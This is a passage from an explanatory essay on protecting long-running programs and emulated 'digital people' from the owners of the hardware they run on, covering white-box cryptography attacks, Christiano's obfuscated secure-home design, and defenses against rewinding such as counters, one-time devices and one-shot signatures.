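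Even the weaker version assumes iO that resists attackers with more than polynomial time. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) weakens that assumption for obfuscating Turing machines, which model programs that accept inputs of any length. Fully succinct iO limits the size of the obfuscated part, but the host still has to process the public ten megabytes through it. A related impossibility result makes it unlikely that the running time could also stay below the size of the public part.

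### Keys inside published software

iO is not yet practical, but companies already ship programs with keys inside. A payment app or a video player, for example, may need to decrypt data on a phone whose owner wants the key. White-box cryptography is an attempt to hide the key in the program by rewriting one particular cipher.

A typical method turns the cipher into lookup tables. One step of AES combines a byte of data with a byte of the key and replaces the result with another byte. A table with 256 entries can do both at once, so the key byte no longer appears separately. Anyone could still work it out from the table, so the designer scrambles the table's outputs and has the next table undo the scrambling. Chow and colleagues published a version of AES like this in 2002, and Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi extracted its key two years later.

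An attacker doesn't have to understand the tables to find the key. Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen showed in 2016 how to record the values a program reads and writes during many runs and analyse them statistically. The attacker guesses one byte of the key and predicts a bit that the cipher should compute from it. If the guess is right, the prediction often matches some pattern in the recordings despite the scrambling. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a 16-byte key takes at most 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

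The WhibOx contests tested how well newer designs resist attack. Designers published the source code of a program with a hidden key, and anyone could try to extract the key. In 2017 contestants broke all 94 AES programs. The toughest, by Biryukov and Udovenko, lasted 28 days. In 2019 three programs were still unbroken when the contest closed, and Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke them the following year. The 2021 contest used ECDSA, a common signature scheme, and no program lasted more than two days.

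These designers were protecting a single well-known calculation, which ought to be easier than protecting a whole agent. Their best entries survived for long enough that they would protect one of Hohl's half-hour agents, although a contest can't rule out a faster attack. Makers of commercial products can keep the design secret and replace the key regularly, which the contest's designers couldn't do.

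### Copies and repeated runs

Someone who copies a white-box decryption program from a phone can run it elsewhere and decrypt the same videos without extracting the key inside it. Even perfect obfuscation would not prevent this, because the obfuscated program is still an ordinary file that can be copied.

In theory, quantum mechanics can prevent a host from copying a program, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Çakan and Goyal store a program in such a state, so that an attacker can't efficiently turn it into two states that both run the program. Their method covers a broad class of cryptographic programs, but it assumes a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and requires the host to have a quantum computer.

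Repeated runs are a more immediate problem for the bicycle agent, because the host can still reset it and run it again. The owner could have the program accept only offers signed by a service that counts them, much like the registries proposed for travelling agents. The host couldn't remove the signature check, because it would be inside the obfuscated code, but the limit would hold only if that service were secure.

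## A proposal to protect a digital person from the owner of the hardware

A digital person is a hypothetical person who exists as running software. Whole brain emulation might create one by scanning a brain in detail and running a software model of it. Nobody can do this yet, but the first emulations of simple animals, such as fruit flies, could arrive within years, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Philosophers disagree about whether an emulated brain could be conscious.

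If a program could have a mind, an operator who read its internal state would be reading that mind. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulated person's mental states, or copy them undetected.

*Secure homes for digital people*, a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, describes how to modify a digital person's code so that she keeps some control even if an adversary gets hold of it. He presented it as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction. A person has more to lose than other software, but the method would work for any long-running program, including the bicycle agent.

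Christiano wants to guarantee that a digital person controls her surroundings and her own mind, and that she has a single timeline, so nobody can copy her or return her to an earlier state without her permission.

### The home

The digital person, here called Mira, lives in a virtual environment where she decides what everything looks like, which messages reach her and in what form. She can visit a virtual world on someone else's server and leave whenever she wants. Nobody else can alter her simulated body or her mental state. She can pause herself for as long as she likes, or permanently. She also has private storage and computers, so she can check signatures and hold encrypted conversations.

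Christiano thought the home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of calculations per second without adding much to the cost of running a human-like person such as Mira.

To protect Mira, someone combines her code with the code of her home and applies indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to the result, although iO is still far from practical. They then destroy every unprotected copy of her. The operator is left with one scrambled program containing both Mira and her home, and can reach her only through messages that the home handles on her terms.

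### One step at a time

iO works on circuits, which take one input and produce one output, while Mira may run for years. Christiano therefore obfuscates a single step and has the host repeat it. Let *C* be the circuit that advances Mira and her home from state *s*ₜ to the next:

(*s*ₜ₊₁, output) = *C*(*s*ₜ, input).

A larger circuit, the controller, contains *C* and a secret key. The host gives the controller Mira's encrypted state and an input. The controller then does the following:

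1. It checks that the encrypted state has a valid signature made with the secret key.
2. It decrypts the state.
3. It applies *C* to the state and the input, which gives a new state and an output.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
5. It returns the encrypted state and the output to the host.

The host stores Mira between steps but never has her in readable form. If the operator changes even one bit of the stored state, the signature no longer matches and the controller stops. The operator therefore can't edit her memories or remove her home.

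Christiano left the security analysis as an exercise for the reader, joking that this is especially hazardous in cryptography. Someone would have to do that analysis carefully, because iO alone isn't guaranteed to hide a key like the one in the controller.

### Guesses about the cost

In 2021 Christiano guessed that obfuscation slows a program down by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. He expected improvements, but probably not enough to obfuscate a whole person. He suggested obfuscating only the controller and doing most of the work in ways that take less computation.

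One option is to run Mira under homomorphic encryption and have the controller verify and decrypt the results. He guessed that this encryption would eventually make programs 100 to 1,000 times slower. The 2026 systems that run Llama 3 on encrypted prompts are still slower than that.

Another option is for the host to do the calculation itself and prove to the controller that the result is correct. He could imagine the computational overhead getting closer to a factor of 2 than to 100. Such a proof doesn't keep the calculation secret, so Mira's state would need to be disguised first. Disguising it could take fairly little computation, because only the state of her brain has to be hidden, not the fact that the host is simulating a brain.

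Christiano wouldn't have been surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of 2, but he also found 10 or 10,000 quite plausible. So wide a range makes it hard to judge whether anyone could afford a home. He expected that some digital people would eventually be able to afford one but most never would, and he hoped that most could feel secure for other reasons.

### Asking again after a rewind

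The controller has no memory of its own, so its only record of Mira's past is the encrypted state that the host supplies. If the operator saves Monday's state and supplies it again on Friday, the signature is still valid, and Mira continues from Monday. If the operator gives the same state to two machines, there are two Miras. As with stale memory in a server, encryption alone can't prevent either, because classical data can always be copied.

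Suppose the operator wants Mira's source code and plans to trick her in three stages, convincing her first that a caller is an old friend, then that her home is about to fail, and finally that sending the friend her code will save her. At each stage, only one in 100 of the operator's approaches would fool her.

In a single conversation, the chance that all three stages work is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. With rewinding, the operator saves Mira's state at the start and tries different approaches until one works, which takes 100 attempts on average. The operator then saves her state again and moves on to the second stage. All three stages take about 300 attempts on average, and Mira remembers only the three that worked. (Each attempt has to be different, because the same state and the same input always give the same answer.)

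The failed attempts help the operator too. If Mira mentions her sister's name in one run, the caller can use it in the next, when Mira won't remember saying it.

Once the operator has her code, they can run her outside the home, where neither guarantee holds. Christiano suggested that a digital person might not give herself access to her own source code, but he thought enough persuasion could probably still get her into trouble. An operator can also send the home trillions of malicious messages to look for a software bug.

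### A counter that signs each input

Christiano's first remedy is a small tamper-resistant device that holds a secret key and a counter. The operator has to send every input to this device, which signs the input together with the current count and then adds one to the count. The controller accepts an input only if the signed count matches Mira's current step.

If Mira and the counter are both at 57 and the operator submits "Hello, it's Tom", the device signs the message with the number 57 and moves on to 58. Mira isn't fooled, so the operator restores her earlier state and submits "Hello, it's Anna". The device signs this message with 58, but the restored Mira needs a 57, so the controller rejects it. The operator can replay Tom's message with its old signature, but this only repeats a conversation that already took place. The chance that the three-stage trick works is therefore back to one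 in a million.

Mira can still choose to copy herself. To do so, she needs the public key of a second device, and the copy then follows that device's count. Ideally, the manufacturer signs the public key of every device it makes, so that the operator can't pass off an imitation device as a genuine one.

She still has to trust the manufacturer and the device's resistance to tampering. An operator who extracted the device's key could sign any input with any number. The device is much simpler than a server processor that has to protect gigabytes of outside memory, so it is probably easier to secure. A trusted third party could do the same job over the network, but every new input would then need a round trip. Christiano acknowledged that she has to trust someone on the outside either way.

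### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

The second remedy uses a simpler device that holds two secrets and reveals either one on request, but never both. The secrets are two signatures by the manufacturer, one on the device's serial number followed by a 0 and the other on the serial number followed by a 1.

Mira's state includes a list of 100 such devices. To advance her, the operator submits an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step. The controller hashes all this into 100 bits, one for each device on the current list. The operator has to retrieve from each device the secret that matches its bit, and the controller checks all 100 signatures before Mira continues.

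With only four devices, two different inputs might give these bits:

| | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, it's Tom" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Hello, it's Anna" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After trying Tom's message, the operator rewinds Mira to try Anna's. This requires the other secret from devices 2 and 4, which they will no longer reveal.

The operator could get around this with two inputs that have the same hash. With a 100-bit hash, finding such a pair takes about 2⁵⁰ attempts, which a well-equipped operator could manage, so a real version would need more devices per step, perhaps 256. Even with 100, Mira would use up 8.64 million devices a day at one input per second. To use fewer, the operator would have to deliver her inputs in batches, which would make conversation slow.

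Christiano thought these devices would be somewhat easier to build than general trusted hardware. Mira still has to trust that they never reveal both secrets and that the manufacturer doesn't supply the missing signatures itself.

### A secret that nobody can copy

The third remedy is meant to work without a trusted manufacturer. A quantum computer can store a superposition, which combines several values in one state. Measuring the superposition gives one of the values and destroys the superposition. The operator can't copy it before measuring it.

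In Christiano's sketch, the operator has a small quantum computer that Mira doesn't trust. It stores 100 superpositions, each of two numbers for which a certain function gives the same result. The operator can measure a superposition to learn one of the numbers, but finding both is too hard. The controller can test whether the superpositions are intact. Before each step, it sends encrypted instructions for turning the old secret into a new one and requires proof that the change is irreversible. If the operator later restores an old copy of Mira, that copy will need a quantum secret that no longer exists.

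Christiano called this a vague idea and gave it at least 85% odds of working. An expert would have to work out how to change the secret safely. The sketch also assumes that the operator can't run Mira's entire home in superposition, because an operator who could would also be able to undo the run and recover the secret. Christiano expected sufficiently large quantum computers to exist eventually. Until then, every input would have to wait for a quantum computer, which could cause delays if there wasn't one on site.

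None of this protects copies made before the secret existed. An operator who has an earlier copy of Mira can start it many times and set up a separate secret each time. A counter added later has the same gap, since older copies don't check for it.

### Signing keys that work only once

Cryptographers have been working on a similar problem under the name of one-shot signatures. A signer creates a public key and a quantum signing key. Signing a message destroys the signing key, so even the signer can't sign a second message. This is impossible with a classical key, because the signer could copy it before signing.

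The public key is a hash, and the signing key is a superposition of many strings that have this hash. A valid signature on a bit is any of these strings that begins with that bit. Suppose the strings are 0011, 0110, 1010 and 1101. To sign a 0, the signer steers the superposition toward the two that begin with 0, measures it and gets, say, 0110. Anyone can check the first bit and the hash. To then sign a 1, the signer would need a second string with the same hash, but the measurement has destroyed the superposition, and finding another string is too hard.

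Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry defined one-shot signatures in 2020 and proposed a way to build them, but their security proof contained a fatal error. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) gave a new construction and the first valid proof. The signer needs programs that help steer the superposition, and iO has to hide the secrets inside those programs. The proof assumes that learning with errors is hard, and that iO and one-way functions resist attackers with more than polynomial time. It is still unknown whether one-shot signatures are possible without iO.

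That construction signs one bit at a time, which makes the keys large. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2026) presents a scheme that signs a whole message at once. Its signing key needs about *λ*² qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, instead of about *λ*⁴, where *λ* is the security level. At a common level of 128, ignoring constant factors, that is 16,384 qubits instead of 268 million. The scheme still requires iO that resists quantum computers. The paper doesn't try to optimise the scheme's running time, because iO would account for most of it.

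The unobfuscated circuits by Muraleedharan and colleagues need between 206 and 2,438 error-corrected qubits for *λ* from 2 to 10. At *λ* = 10, making one key takes about 678 million operations. To save resources, the design leaves out a scrambling step from the 2025 construction. As a result, someone who knows the public key could make a second signing key. The researchers found that obfuscating more of the circuit would stop the simplest version of this attack, but not every version.

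These papers are about signatures and payments, but such keys could also replace Mira's counter. Her state would contain a public key. For each input, the operator would create a new pair of keys and use the old signing key to sign both the input and the new public key. The controller would check the signature, advance Mira and store the new public key. A rewound Mira would need a second signature from a key that no longer exists. Shmueli and Zhandry describe a similar chain for passing quantum money from one person to the next.

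Relying on iO wouldn't add much to Mira's risk, because her home already depends on it. Someone trustworthy has to generate the scheme's public programs and keep the secrets inside them safe, but whoever obfuscates her home could do that at the same time. A quantum computer big enough to run the whole home in superposition would presumably still be a threat.

### Objections and replies

In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader asked why a digital person would live on someone else's machine instead of keeping physical control of her own. Christiano replied that keeping physical control was plan A. But he guessed that most digital people would live in densely packed "cities" so they could talk to each other quickly, which would probably leave them vulnerable to whoever controlled the infrastructure. Even then, he expected people to rely mostly on trust rather than elaborate cryptography.

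The same reader argued that being forced to retreat into one's home is solitary confinement. The reply was that two people in separate homes could have a call that feels like being in the same room. They could also encrypt the call and verify each other's identity, so the operator couldn't listen in or impersonate a friend. But the operator carries the messages and can stop delivering them. Mira could then only occupy herself at home or pause. She could invite a friend's program into her home, but the friend would have to trust her completely or bring a protected home of their own. Running one protected home inside another multiplies the slowdowns, so if each made a program run 100 times slower, the friend's program would run 10,000 times slower.

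The operator can also delete Mira, and her single timeline makes this harder to repair. A backup from last year can't just resume, because the counter has moved on. It would have to process every signed input since then in the same order, and an operator who deletes her has no reason to keep those inputs. Defenders of the proposal answered that a hostile operator who can't exploit Mira wouldn't bother to run her. That is reasonable if the operator wants free labour or secrets, but it doesn't help against one who only wants to delete her.

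Another reader pointed out that an operator might not need to copy Mira. The operator could train a model on her past conversations and use it to predict how she would respond after a rewind. They could then practise the three-stage trick on the model and use the best approach on the real Mira. The model might not be very accurate, but neither a counter nor a quantum secret would prevent the operator from practising on it.

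### Protection from outside the program

Chomanski thinks the vulnerability of emulated people is mainly a problem for institutions to solve. He defines one person as vulnerable to another if she needs something that only the other can provide and the other is free to withhold it. Mira's home limits what an operator can do to her, but she still depends on the operator for computing time. She would be less vulnerable if several independent companies could run her, and Chomanski argues for competing institutions over a single central one. But competition would help her only if she could leave, and her current operator has the latest copy of her state, so she might need a law that makes the operator hand it over.

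*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* proposes starting with secure computers and spreading a digital mind over several servers, so she doesn't depend on any one of them. It names secure homes as the long-term goal.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014), published before Christiano's essay, connected the risks of brain emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg were concerned more with geopolitical stability than with the safety of any one emulated person. They argued that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can effectively protect their computing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. They also thought emulation would probably be safer if it arrived early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

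Computer security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively expected openness to make it safer, and recommended open research and open-source software. Christiano's design would be compatible with this, because the home's software could be published without exposing Mira's state or the controller's key. An unprotected scan of her brain would still need to be kept secret, because publishing it would expose her completely.
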